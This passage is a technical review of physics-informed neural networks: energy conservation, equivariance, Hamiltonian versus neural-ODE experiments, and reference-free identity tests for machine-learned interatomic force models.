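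A combined system can also gain energy if its parts exchange data only at intervals. For example, one program can simulate the block and another its spring, with the two swapping velocity and force every h units of time. During each interval, the block's program holds the force fixed and the spring's program holds the velocity fixed. Each program solves its own equations exactly, but together they take an explicit Euler step, so the energy grows with every exchange. If the block's program runs first and passes its new velocity to the spring's program, the step becomes symplectic Euler, and the energy stays bounded as long as h is small enough.

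Engineers call this way of running programs together co-simulation. *Energy Conservation and Power Bonds in Co-Simulations* (2016) defines the residual power at a connection as −(P₁ + P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the powers computed on its two sides. The residual is zero when the two powers cancel. *Energy Conservation and Coupling Error Reduction in Non-Iterative Co-Simulations* (2016) uses the energy error from a nonzero residual to choose how often the programs exchange data.

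### Symmetry of random predictions

A Markov kernel describes a simulator with random output. Write k(A | x) for the probability that the output falls in a set A when the input is x. The kernel is equivariant if

k(gA | gx) = k(A | x)

for every transformation g, input x and set A, where gA is the set A after the transformation. In other words, rotating the input rotates the whole distribution of outputs.

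For example, suppose the next velocity of a dust grain is its current velocity plus a random kick. The kernel is equivariant if the kicks have the same distribution in every direction, but not if they are stronger along one axis, even if the average output still rotates correctly.

For a random simulator, Cornish (2024), in *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, requires the output for a rotated input to match the rotated output only in distribution, so individual samples can differ. For example, if a simulator adds a random kick u to its input x, then applying a rotation g to the input and keeping the same kick gives gx + u, which generally differs from the rotated output g(x + u).

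Chaining equivariant kernels gives another equivariant kernel. If y is drawn from k given x, and z from m given y, then transforming x transforms the distribution of y and therefore the distribution of z.

The argument assumes that the parts draw their random numbers independently. Suppose the first part outputs a random unit vector (u₁, u₂) in the plane, and the second adds another random unit vector to its input. Both are equivariant if every direction is equally likely. But if the second part reuses the first vector with one sign changed, as (u₁, −u₂), the sum is (2u₁, 0), which always lies on the horizontal axis, so the combination is not equivariant.

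### Conservation in every run and on average

Random motion can conserve energy in every run or only on average. Give the block on its spring a drag γ and random kicks of strength σ, as if air molecules were hitting it. Its mean energy changes at the rate

σ²/2 − γE[p²]

where E[p²] is the mean of p². Without drag, the mean grows steadily at the rate σ²/2, a special case of the formula in *Drift-preserving numerical integrators for stochastic Hamiltonian systems* (2019). If σ² = γ, the kicks and the drag balance once E[p²] reaches ½, and the mean energy then stays at ½. The energy of a single run keeps wandering, and at any moment it has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the mean.

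Baez and Fong (2012) prove in *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes* that, for a Markov process with finitely many states, a quantity O is constant in every run exactly when the means of O and O² are both constant for every starting distribution. A statistical test therefore needs to check both means. They use a three-state example to show why the mean of O is not enough. O is 0, 1 and 2 in the three states, and the system jumps from the middle state to either of the others with equal probability and then stays there. Starting from the middle, the mean of O remains 1, but the mean of O² rises from 1 towards 2.

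The proof looks at the squared change in O when the system moves from state x to state y. Its mean is

E[O(y)²] − 2O(x)E[O(y)] + O(x)²

If both means are constant, this equals O(x)² − 2O(x)² + O(x)² = 0, so O never changes.

The condition on starting distributions matters in practice. If runs of the kicked spring start from its long-run distribution, the mean energy and mean squared energy both stay constant, even though no single run conserves energy. If every run starts from the same state instead, the energies begin equal and then spread out, which shows that energy is not conserved.

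Noise and exact conservation are compatible. A network that turns the spring's state through a random angle conserves its energy in every run. Di Persio, Ehrhardt and Outaleb (2026), in *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, say that individual runs of noisy systems don't conserve energy, but their own first test system does. Its equations are

dq = (p − q/2)dt + p dW,  dp = (−q − p/2)dt − q dW

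for unit mass and stiffness, where dW is the random input. The noise pushes the state along its circle, and the −q/2 and −p/2 terms cancel the outward drift that such pushes would otherwise cause.

Di Persio and colleagues distinguish strong passivity, where the energy never rises by more than the work done on the system in any run, from weak passivity, where this holds on average. An antisymmetric J and positive damping don't guarantee either, because noise can add energy. Weak passivity holds if the damping removes at least as much energy as the noise adds at every state. The kicked spring fails this condition at p = 0. If every part meets the condition, the whole does too, since a balanced connection adds no energy and the rates for the parts add up. *Stochastic port-Hamiltonian systems* (2019) shows that Dirac structures still compose when the parts are random.

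A balance that holds only in a component's long-run distribution can fail when that component is joined to another. Suppose a spring with strong random kicks and light drag is joined to one with weak kicks and heavy drag. Energy flows to the second spring, whose drag removes it faster than the first spring's kicks replace it, so the mean total energy falls until the pair reaches a new balance.

### Markov categories

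Cornish uses Markov categories to prove such results for whole networks of parts. A category consists of objects, arrows between them (called morphisms), and a rule for composing an arrow into an object with an arrow out of it. Here the objects are spaces of possible states and the arrows are Markov kernels.

A Markov category also has operations for running two arrows side by side with independent randomness, and for swapping, copying and discarding data. Diagrams show arrows as boxes and data as wires. The operations obey fixed rules, such as that running a kernel and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. Copying distinguishes random arrows from deterministic ones, because two copies of one coin toss always agree, but two separate tosses may not.

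The equivariant arrows form their own Markov category, in which each object is a space together with a rule for how the transformations act on it. A direction that rotates is therefore a different object from a pair of plain numbers, so the faulty chain that returned d₁ as an energy is not a valid composition. Any valid diagram of equivariant parts is equivariant, so no further calculation is needed to check it.

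This language can also express conservation in every run, as the condition that k followed by the energy function H is the same arrow as H alone. If m also conserves H, then so does k followed by m, because k, m and H in sequence reduce to H. Expressing conservation on average requires an extra operation that takes means.

Cornish uses this framework to make any random network k equivariant, even if it has no built-in symmetry:

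1. Draw a transformation g from a second kernel, γ, given the input x.
2. Run k on g⁻¹x to obtain y.
3. Output gy.

The kernel γ must already be equivariant, so that transforming x by r changes the distribution of g to that of rg. The network k then receives (rg)⁻¹rx = g⁻¹x, the same input as before, and the final output is rgy. For rotations, γ can draw g uniformly. Cornish warns that this may perform poorly by itself and suggests using it to symmetrise a learned γ instead.

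If k conserves an energy H that g does not change, the procedure conserves H too, because H(gy) = H(y) = H(g⁻¹x) = H(x), where y is k's output on g⁻¹x. Cornish proves that averaging the outputs into a single prediction preserves equivariance for rotations and shifts, but averaging can break energy conservation. On the spring, the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each have energy ½, while their average, (0, 0), has energy 0.

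These proofs cover how the components are combined, so the trained components still need to be checked. If γ is a trained network with no built-in symmetry, the argument for the whole procedure fails unless γ turns out to be equivariant. Someone also has to check that the code draws independent random numbers and that the assumed transformations match the symmetries of the physical data. Accuracy needs separate evidence, because even a kernel that ignores its input and outputs a uniformly random direction is equivariant.

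## Controlled experiments on what the built-in structure contributes

Testing whether built-in structure improves a simulator's predictions takes experiments in which the researchers know the true physics and change one ingredient of the network at a time, because the proofs so far don't show that it does. In such experiments, building in energy conservation has helped less than its reputation suggests. Building in rotational symmetry has a clearer benefit, although training on rotated examples can recover much of it.

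### The 2019 tests

Greydanus and colleagues compared their Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one on the spring and four other systems. For an ideal pendulum, they used a training set of the same size as the spring's. They had only one recording of a real pendulum, so they trained on the first four-fifths and tested on the rest. They also simulated 1,000 near-circular orbits of two bodies that attract each other. Finally, they used video frames of a pendulum, and another network compressed the frames into two numbers that served as q and p.

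After training, they ran each network forward from a test state and took the mean squared difference between the energy of the predicted motion and the true energy. The table gives this energy error alongside the test loss, which measures how well a network fits individual data points. All figures are in thousandths.

| System | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
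|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Pendulum on video | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The spring's true energies ranged from 0.2 to 1. Mean squared errors of 170 and 0.38 thousandths correspond to typical errors of 0.41 and 0.02. On the ideal pendulum, the mean squared errors were 42 ± 10 and 25 ± 5 thousandths, which correspond to typical errors of 0.20 and 0.16, and the uncertainty ranges nearly overlap. The integrator was accurate enough to hold Ĥ almost constant in both cases, so nearly all of the Hamiltonian network's error on the pendulum must have come from the difference between Ĥ and H.

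On the real pendulum, which has friction, the ordinary network fitted individual points better than the network with built-in structure, but its energy error over a rollout was 28 times larger.

None of this shows which property helped. Unlike an ordinary network, a Hamiltonian network conserves an energy and is symplectic, but it also learns a different function. In the two-body test, it also fitted individual points ten times better, so its advantage on energy there may not have come from conservation.

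### Taking the Hamiltonian network apart

Gruver and colleagues set out to separate these properties. They list four ingredients of a Hamiltonian network:

- It predicts rates of change, which an integrator turns into motion, instead of predicting the next state.
- It often has second-order structure, meaning that positions change only through velocities, so the network has to learn only the accelerations.
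- It conserves its learned energy.
- Its motion is symplectic.

The main test systems, all frictionless, were chains of pendulums described by angles and spring-linked pendulums described in Cartesian coordinates. The baseline was a neural ODE, an ordinary network that also predicts rates of change and is trained through an integrator. The test rollouts were 20 times as long as the training rollouts.

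They first plotted each network's error in the true energy against its error in the predicted state. The points for both kinds of network scattered around the same line. A Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy better only to the extent that it predicted the motion better, so they concluded that energy conservation can't explain its advantage.

The plot doesn't quite establish that. If conserving Ĥ kept the predicted states accurate, both errors would fall together and the points would still lie on the line. The plot shows that Hamiltonian networks conserve energy no better than their accuracy would suggest, but it doesn't show what makes them accurate.

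Their next experiment is more direct. Let F be a network's vector field and DF the matrix of its derivatives. On the whole of phase space, F comes from some energy function exactly when the matrix J·DF is symmetric. For a single pair (q, p), this just means that the divergence is zero. They therefore trained neural ODEs with an added penalty,

|(J·DF)ᵀ − J·DF|²

which pushes an ordinary network towards Hamiltonian motion without making it learn Ĥ. Even at the best penalty weight, the effect on long rollouts was negligible. For systems with more than a couple of degrees of freedom, the networks that came closest to being symplectic tended to predict worse. A penalty only acts on the states where training evaluates it, so this is stronger evidence against approximate Hamiltonian structure than against the exact kind.

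Second-order structure made the biggest difference to accuracy. An ordinary network for the spring has to learn from noisy data that q changes at the rate p. With second-order structure, fixed code supplies that equation and the network learns only how p changes. A Hamiltonian network gets the same benefit if its designer writes Ĥ as pᵀM⁻¹p/2 + V(q), with separate networks for M and V. When Gruver and colleagues added second-order structure to the neural ODE, it became nearly as accurate as the Hamiltonian network. The Hamiltonian network did much worse when a single network produced Ĥ. Second-order structure doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved, because the learned acceleration can still contain a false drag term such as −γp.

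A gap remained for systems described by angles. For a chain of pendulums, the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations, so Ĥ is easier to learn. For the spring pendulums, where these formulas are about equally complicated, the gap disappeared and the neural ODE with second-order structure was sometimes slightly ahead. On a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor, however, the plain neural ODE beat both of the more structured networks, which Gruver and colleagues tentatively attribute to the difficulty of training Hamiltonian networks on complex systems.

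They also tried MuJoCo, a simulator of jointed robots with motors and ground contact. They trained on 40,000 short snippets from robots that had learned to move, and tested on rollouts of 200 steps. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, while neural ODEs with second-order structure did best. The Hamiltonian form made the training data hard to fit, which isn't surprising for robots that gain energy from motors and lose it on impact. All the models used Euler steps, which don't keep Ĥ constant, so the experiment tested the Hamiltonian form more than exact conservation.

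### Later evidence on Hamiltonian structure

Li and colleagues (2026) varied the form of Ĥ while keeping the Hamiltonian structure. Their model, which builds Ĥ from local kinetic and potential terms, had a rollout error of 0.0049 on a chain of eight masses. Merging the kinetic and potential terms raised the error to 0.038, and removing locality raised it to 0.055. On a second chain with a different spring law, the error rose from 0.0067 to 0.071 with merged terms and 0.38 without locality. The number of weights hardly changed between versions. Every version conserves its own Ĥ, so conservation alone doesn't make a network accurate.

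The form of Ĥ mattered even more outside the training range. The researchers trained networks on a pendulum with energies up to 4 and tested them at 6 and 8. A standard Hamiltonian network had an error of 1.3, where 1 is roughly the variance of the true motion, while their own model had an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. They attribute this to their model's kinetic energy, which is proportional to p² by construction and so remains correct at higher speeds.

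These results support Gruver and colleagues' claim that separating kinetic from potential energy helps. They don't test the group's other claim, that conservation adds little, because every version included conservation.

Some evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In the pendulum tests by Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, the true-energy error of ordinary networks kept growing while that of Hamiltonian networks levelled off. Second-order structure also can't explain the 2019 spring result, because a single network produced Ĥ there, so neither model had that structure.

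These findings may differ because the systems have different numbers of dimensions. The spring and the single pendulum each have two-dimensional states. Holding Ĥ constant confines such a system to a curve, so if Ĥ is accurate, the main error left is in timing. An eight-mass chain has a 16-dimensional state, so holding Ĥ constant still leaves 15 dimensions in which errors can occur.

### Equivariance at scale

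The main alternative to building in a symmetry constraint is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, using simulated scenes of 3 to 10 rigid objects that fall and collide. A network had to predict the objects' positions at the next time step from their surfaces at the previous two.

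One experiment compared an ordinary transformer, a general-purpose network design, with an equivariant one, whose outputs shift, rotate and reflect along with its inputs. The direction of gravity was an input that rotated with the scene. Fixed code kept the objects rigid in both cases, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the symmetry.

One series of experiments held training compute fixed and varied the number of distinct examples. The equivariant transformer had a large advantage when examples were scarce. Data augmentation removed this advantage after thousands of training epochs.

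In another series, data were practically unlimited and compute ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Augmentation makes no difference in this regime, since every example is already new. The equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every level of compute. The fitted losses fall as C^(−0.236) for the equivariant model and C^(−0.268) for the ordinary one, where C is the compute. These fits would mean that the advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8 over the range tested, but the two rates could be equal within the uncertainties.

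The operation counts are idealised. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time, and that their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. By their fit, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with compute. They trained four kinds of force model on up to 34 million molecular structures and measured how quickly the loss fell.

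| Model | How it treats rotation | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained graph network | Learns it from data | 28% |
| Extended EGNN | Exact, with vector features | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Exact, with distances and angles among up to four atoms | 44% |
| eSEN | Exact, with higher-order tensor features | 60% |

The ranking also held when they measured time on identical hardware, so it doesn't depend on using idealised counts. But I don't think symmetry explains most of the differences in the table. Three of the models respect rotations exactly, and the gap between EGNN and eSEN is far larger than the gap between EGNN and the unconstrained network. Richer geometric features seem to account for more of the improvement than exact symmetry does. Raising the order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also made its loss fall faster, although its symmetry was exact in both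 cases.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested data augmentation as a substitute for built-in symmetry. Training the unconstrained network on five extra rotated copies of every molecule took six times as much compute and didn't change the rate of improvement. When they cut the data to 1% and repeated it 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting. The augmented network then improved at the same rate as one trained on fresh data, but it still fell further behind eSEN as compute grew. In both studies, augmentation made up for a shortage of data but not for the difference between architectures when data were plentiful.

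Comparing different architectures leaves some doubt about what causes a difference in performance. Vadgama and colleagues reduced this doubt by building Rapidash, a single architecture whose degree of equivariance they could vary. The more constrained versions did better when the symmetry matched the task. Giving the less constrained versions more internal features narrowed the gap but did not close it.

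### Training on part of a symmetry group

The advantage is easier to see when the training data cover only some orientations. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained small world models on a 90-degree range of orientations and tested them on the rest. Each model had an encoder that compresses an observation and a predictor that predicts the next compressed state.

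For an equivariant model, a short proof settles the result in advance. Let F(x) be the prediction from an observation x, and y the correct answer. If a rotation g turns them into gF(x) and gy, the error becomes

|gF(x) − gy| = |g(F(x) − y)| = |F(x) − y|

because rotations preserve length. If the true dynamics have the symmetry, the error is therefore the same at every orientation, whatever the weights are.

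In a test with three-dimensional point clouds, the equivariant model's relative error was 0.23 at every orientation, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. This is only moderately good, and the proof does not limit the size of the error. For an ordinary network trained without augmentation, the worst error at new orientations was typically 17 times the error on its training range. Training with rotated examples that covered the whole group reduced this ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46 across Wang's tests.

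Wang repeated the test on recordings of a real robot arm, which mostly pointed downwards. The two networks were about equally accurate at the recorded orientations, with relative errors of 0.003 and 0.004. When Wang rotated the recordings in every direction, the ordinary network's error grew 11-fold and the equivariant network's stayed the same. Wang rotated only the recordings, not the robot, so the test assumes that the arm's motion has full rotational symmetry. That is reasonable for the geometry of the arm's pose but not for the effect of gravity on its motors.

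An equivariant model's symmetry guarantee can be lost when the planner using it isn't equivariant. In a simulated task of pushing a block to a target angle, Wang tested an equivariant model and an ordinary one, each with an equivariant planner, and rotated 48 tasks. The equivariant model's final angle error didn't change, while the ordinary model's rose by 3.7 degrees on average. With a planner that lacked the symmetry, the equivariant model's error changed by up to 34 degrees on individual tasks, though the average change was close to zero.

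### What augmentation leaves behind

Training on every rotation of every example makes the training loss symmetric, but the trained network may still not be equivariant. For example, the loss might be (y² − 1)², where y is a weight that breaks the symmetry unless it is zero. This loss is the same for y and −y, and its slope at y = 0 is zero, so training that starts exactly there stays there. But y = 0 is a local maximum, so any small perturbation sends training to y = 1 or y = −1, where the network is not equivariant.

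Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) describe the general case in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*. Under certain conditions on the architecture, augmented training that starts from equivariant weights keeps them equivariant, but training that starts near equivariant weights need not converge to them. They prove that a strong enough penalty on the non-equivariant part of the weights makes training converge to equivariance. In the example, adding γy²/2 to the loss turns the hump into a valley once γ exceeds 4.

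An experiment tested this on handwritten digits and quarter-turn rotations. With a very weak penalty, even the augmented networks drifted away from equivariance. With a moderate penalty, the augmented networks stayed close to equivariance, while those without augmentation drifted considerably. The proof assumes idealised training that averages over the whole group at every step, and the experiment was small.

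Averaging over many networks also helps. In the example, half of all training runs should end at y = 1 and half at y = −1, so their average prediction can be symmetric even though no single network is. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) proves a version of this for networks whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. If the distribution starts out symmetric, augmented training keeps it symmetric under mild conditions, and the mean prediction is exactly equivariant. In practice, a program averages a finite number T of sampled networks, which introduces some error. The paper's bound on this error shrinks as 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

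### Whether small rotational errors matter

A small violation may not affect anything a scientist wants to compute. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, tested this with a force model for water that learned rotational symmetry from data augmentation alone. Its training set had only 1,593 structures, all of bulk water. They compared the model with a version of itself that averages its predictions over a grid of rotations, often 36. This is one of the cleanest comparisons available because averaging brings the model much closer to exact symmetry without changing any weights.

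In a one-nanosecond simulation of 512 molecules of liquid water at room temperature, the molecules showed almost no preferred direction, even without averaging. Their spacing and the rates at which they moved and turned were the same with and without averaging, within statistical error. In ice, the two versions' forces differed by less than 0.1% of their typical size. The error in relative energies was about 0.02 millielectronvolts per molecule, compared with differences of 0.3 between ice structures.

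A single molecule in a vacuum was a harder test because the model had never trained on one. The molecule's angular momentum should have stayed constant, but its direction slowly changed. This happened because the model's energy depended slightly on the molecule's orientation, which produced a false torque. The simulation stayed stable for several nanoseconds, and averaging greatly slowed the change in direction.

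The liquid simulation could not have revealed this fault directly, because angular momentum isn't conserved in a periodic box anyway. The results suggest that learned symmetry is good enough for bulk water, but they provide less evidence about isolated molecules. Langer and colleagues also warn that no amount of testing can rule out an input on which the model fails badly.

### Why augmentation teaches rotation but not energy conservation

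A program can make new correct examples by rotating a molecule and its forces together, without computing any physics. Three angles, each with a limited range, describe every rotation, so random sampling covers the possible rotations well. Langer and colleagues suggest this is partly why networks learn rotations from fairly small datasets.

Energy conservation has no such rule. The matching symmetry is a shift in time, but a training example for the spring doesn't include the time, so the shift leaves the example unchanged. An ordinary network that takes only the state as input already has this symmetry, whatever its weights. It lacks the other condition of Noether's theorem, that the motion derives from an energy function.

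Gruver and colleagues used that condition for their penalty. It concerns how the predicted rates vary from one state to the next, whereas a single example gives the rate at only one state. More examples from a frictionless spring will shrink the network's errors, but the loss doesn't depend on whether an error conserves energy. An error of 0.01 in the predicted rate adds the same amount to the loss whether it points along the circle or outward, although only the outward error adds energy.

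Augmenting with other symmetries doesn't generally fix this. In the earlier example of two particles that chase each other, the dynamics are symmetric under every rotation and reflection, but the energy still grows without limit.

Running the recordings backwards comes closest. For a frictionless spring, reversing the state (q, p) with rates (q̇, ṗ) gives another correct example, (q, −p) with rates (−q̇, ṗ). These reversed examples rule out a steady outward spiral, because its reverse is an inward spiral. But they still allow an outward push proportional to p, which adds energy while the block moves one way and removes it while the block moves back.

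## Testing trained models against exact physical identities

A network that learns a conservation law or symmetry from data isn't guaranteed to obey it exactly, so researchers have to measure how closely it does. They usually compare its predictions with reference values. For a force model, these values come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are slow and depend on the chosen approximation. An identity test needs no reference values because it checks an equation that every physically valid model must satisfy exactly. For example, testing whether a molecule's predicted energy stays the same under rotation doesn't require knowing its true energy.

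A small example shows how the tests differ. Suppose a network outputs the force on a particle in a plane as

F = (−x − cy, −y + cx)

together with the energy E = (x² + y²)/2. The terms without c are the pull of a spring towards the origin, and E is the energy of that spring alone. The terms with c push the particle sideways, at right angles to the spring. With c = 0.1, the push is only a tenth as strong as the pull. But no energy function has this F as its gradient, and a particle circling anticlockwise gains energy on every lap.

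### Rotate and compare

For any rotation Q, a force model must satisfy

E(Qx) = E(x),  F(Qx) = QF(x)

The tester applies several random rotations and records the differences. The sideways push passes this test because it rotates with the particle. It would fail if the tester used reflections, because a mirror turns an anticlockwise push into a clockwise one.

Comparing only energies can miss a broken rotational symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) demonstrates this by adding a term kΣ(xᵢ·n)² to a correct energy, where n is a fixed direction in the laboratory. The 13-atom cluster it uses is so symmetric that this sum is the same in every orientation, so rotating the cluster doesn't change the energy. But the extra forces always point along n instead of rotating with the cluster, so comparing the forces reveals the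 error.

The result also depends on which structures the tester rotates. *MLIP Arena* (2025), which describes a benchmark platform for force models, reports a rotation test on 500 inorganic materials and measures how unfamiliar each structure is compared with the training data. Two versions of ORB, a model that learned rotational symmetry from data, had larger rotation errors on less familiar structures. The models with built-in rotational symmetry had no rotation error.

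Even exact symmetry in the network doesn't guarantee a symmetric result from a longer calculation. When an atom in a simple crystal hops into a neighboring empty site, the energy barrier must be the same in both directions. *MLIP Arena* reports no strong connection between built-in equivariance and how well models met this requirement. This may be because the calculation first lets the atoms settle, and on a bumpy energy surface they can settle differently at the two ends of the atom's path.

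### The Lie derivative

Instead of choosing particular angles, a tester can measure how fast the error appears as a rotation begins. Let ρ(t) rotate the input through an angle t about some axis, and let ρ′(−t) undo the corresponding rotation of the output. The Lie derivative of a function f is

ℒf(x) = d/dt [ρ′(−t) f(ρ(t)x)] at t = 0

If f is equivariant, the bracket doesn't depend on t and the derivative is zero. For an energy, the output doesn't rotate, and each atom moves at the rate n × xᵢ, where n is the rotation axis. The Lie derivative is then Σ(n × xᵢ)·∂E/∂xᵢ, which for gradient forces is minus the total torque about n. This false torque slowly changed the angular momentum of the single water molecule that Langer and colleagues simulated.

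*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) defines the Local Equivariance Error as the average size of this derivative over a dataset, scaled by the size of the output. A useful feature is that the derivative obeys the chain rule. If layer m follows layer f, then

ℒ(m∘f)(x) = ℒm(f(x)) + Dm·ℒf(x)

where Dm is the matrix of derivatives of m at f(x). The first term is the error that m introduces, and the second is the error from f after it has passed through m. A researcher can therefore trace a broken symmetry to particular layers, although errors from different layers may cancel. The method works for any transformation that varies continuously. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025), for example, applies it to networks whose behaviour should not depend on a signal's sampling frequency.

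If the Lie derivative is zero for every axis and every input, the function respects all rotations, because small rotations add up to large ones. A derivative of zero at only the tested inputs does not prove this. The method also cannot test reflections, because no series of small rotations adds up to a reflection.

### Asymmetry of the force Jacobian

The Jacobian J of a force model is the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which describe how the force along coordinate i changes when coordinate j moves. If the forces are the gradient of a smooth energy, this entry equals −∂²E/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, so J must be symmetric. Bigi and colleagues measure the violation by

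λ = ‖J_anti‖/‖J‖,  J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. λ is 0 for forces that come from an energy and 1 for forces with no such component. In the example, J has rows (−1, −c) and (c, −1), so λ = c/√(1 + c²), or about 0.1.

On a few structures of liquid water, Bigi and colleagues found λ between 0.004 and 0.032 for four models with direct forces. Models with a larger λ tended to be less stable in simulations. But a small λ can still hide a serious fault, because nearby atoms dominate both norms. When they computed the ratio separately for each pair of atoms, it approached 1 at large distances. The violation therefore matters most, in relative terms, for slow movements involving many atoms.

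Computing the whole of J takes about 3N evaluations of the model for N atoms. Hänseroth and Dreßler avoid this by drawing pairs of random unit vectors u and w, each with one component per coordinate, and computing

wᵀJu − uᵀJw = wᵀ(J − Jᵀ)u

This is zero for every pair exactly when J is symmetric. They estimate Ju as [F(x + εu) − F(x − εu)]/2ε for a small ε, so each pair needs only four force calculations, however large the system. They report the average size of the difference, but the same numbers also give an estimate of λ:

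λ² ≈ mean[(wᵀJu − uᵀJw)²] / (4 × mean[(wᵀJu)²])

An even simpler version shifts one coordinate and measures the force along another, then swaps the two. This can miss a violation that doesn't involve the chosen coordinates. When Hänseroth and Dreßler added a sideways force around the vertical axis, only pairs of an x coordinate and a y coordinate showed the violation.

### Work around a closed loop

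Forces that come from an energy do no net work when the atoms move around any path and return to where they started:

W = ∮ Σⱼ Fⱼ·dxⱼ = 0

In the example, an anticlockwise circle of radius r gives W = 2πcr². For r = 1 and c = 0.1, this is 0.63, more than the 0.5 units of energy stored in the spring at that radius.

A loop can also reveal jumps in the energy, which the Jacobian test misses. Suppose the learned energy jumps when an atom's list of neighbours changes. J is still symmetric on either side of the jump, but the work around a loop that crosses it twice can be nonzero, because the jump can differ in size at the two crossings.

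The difficulty is choosing the loop. A path that goes out and back along the same line gives zero work for any force that depends only on position, and a loop in one plane can miss a force that acts in another. Bigi and colleagues consider the choice arbitrary and prefer to measure energy drift in simulations.

### Force against the slope of the energy

Some networks with direct forces also predict an energy, which allows a direct comparison. If one atom moves a distance s along a bond with direction b, then

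F·b = −dE/ds

Hänseroth and Dreßler move the atom up to 0.15 ångströms each way and estimate the slope from the predicted energies. This kind of scan cannot detect violations perpendicular to the direction of movement. In the example, the force along any line through the origin is −r and the slope of E is r, so the test finds no error.

A failed scan shows only that the forces don't match the energy the model outputs. They might match a different energy, because in one dimension every continuous force is minus the slope of some energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler show this with two versions of a two-atom molecule that have identical forces. The version whose energy matches the forces scores 1.00, and the other scores 0.43.

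*MLIP Arena* applies the same test to pairs of identical atoms of elements across the periodic table. The average mismatch was 0.07 electronvolts per ångström for MACE-MP, which uses gradient forces, and about 10 for the two ORB models. But SevenNet, which also uses gradient forces, had the largest mismatch, 34. *MLIP Arena* concludes that gradient-based predictions may be non-conservative, but a measurement problem is more likely, because differentiating a smooth energy cannot give a mismatch. The scans start with the atoms at less than half their normal bond length, where a very steep or broken energy curve can make the estimated slope inaccurate. In less extreme scans by Hänseroth and Dreßler, the SevenNet models scored at least 0.96 out of 1.

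### Time reversal

If a simulation runs forward for a while, reverses all the velocities and runs for the same time again, it should return to its starting positions. This sounds like a test of energy conservation, but the Verlet method passes it with almost any force. With unit masses, one step is

p* = p + (h/2)F(q),  q′ = q + hp*,  p′ = p* + (h/2)F(q′)

If we start from q′ with momentum −p′, the first update gives −p′ + (h/2)F(q′) = −p*. The position then becomes q′ − hp* = q, and the last update gives −p* + (h/2)F(q) = −p. The second step therefore exactly reverses the first, whether or not F comes from an energy.

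Hänseroth and Dreßler confirmed this by rotating every force in a correct model by 0.05 radians. The atoms still returned to within 10⁻¹⁵ ångströms of where they started, although in a longer run the model gained 3.3 electronvolts of energy in 800 femtoseconds. The test can, however, catch a force that depends on something besides the current positions. When a program updated its neighbour lists only occasionally, the atoms missed their starting point by 0.01 ångströms because the lists differed between the outward and return journeys.

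### Fourteen tests on 64 force models

Hänseroth and Dreßler combine most of these ideas into a suite of fourteen tests.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Energy stays the same and forces rotate |
| Reflection | A stress that mirror symmetry forbids in a test crystal is zero |
| Description of the crystal | Results don't depend on the choice of repeating cell, the numbering of atoms or a shift of all atoms |
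| Flat directions | At the model's own energy minimum, exactly six independent movements meet no resistance: three shifts and three rotations |
| Three atoms | The energy not explained by pairs fades steadily as one atom leaves, and J is symmetric |
| Bond scan | Force matches the slope of the energy |
| Push and response | Coordinates i and j affect each other's forces equally |
| Stress and force | The effect of moving an atom on the stress matches the effect of deforming the crystal on the force |
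| Stress and energy | Stress matches the slope of the energy as the crystal deforms |
| Time reversal | A reversed simulation returns to its start |
| Temperature from forces | It matches the temperature computed from speeds |
| Virial theorem | Forces multiplied by displacements balance the kinetic energy on average |
| Equipartition | Each vibration has its share of thermal energy |
| Smoothness | Stretching a bond gives a single energy minimum without jumps or kinks |

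The score for each test is exp(−d/s), where d is the deviation and s is a scale fixed for that test. A perfect result scores 1, and a deviation equal to s scores 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of these scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The control is the Lennard-Jones potential, a textbook formula in which pairs of atoms repel at short distances and attract at longer ones. The tests detected every fault deliberately added to the control, one for each test.

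They then ran the suite on 64 pretrained force models, using small clusters and crystals of ten elements. The median time per model was 24 minutes on one workstation. All 64 models have small reported errors on conventional test data, but their overall scores ranged from 0.95 for a version of MACE to 0.01 for ORB-v2.

On the rotation test, models with built-in symmetry from the MACE, NequIP and SevenNet families scored above 0.98. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which learn the symmetry from data, scored close to zero. Some models preserve symmetry under rotations but not reflections. DPA-4-Pro, for instance, scored 0.99 on rotations and 0.04 on reflections. Averaging the predicted stress over a crystal and its inverted image fixes this but doubles the computation.

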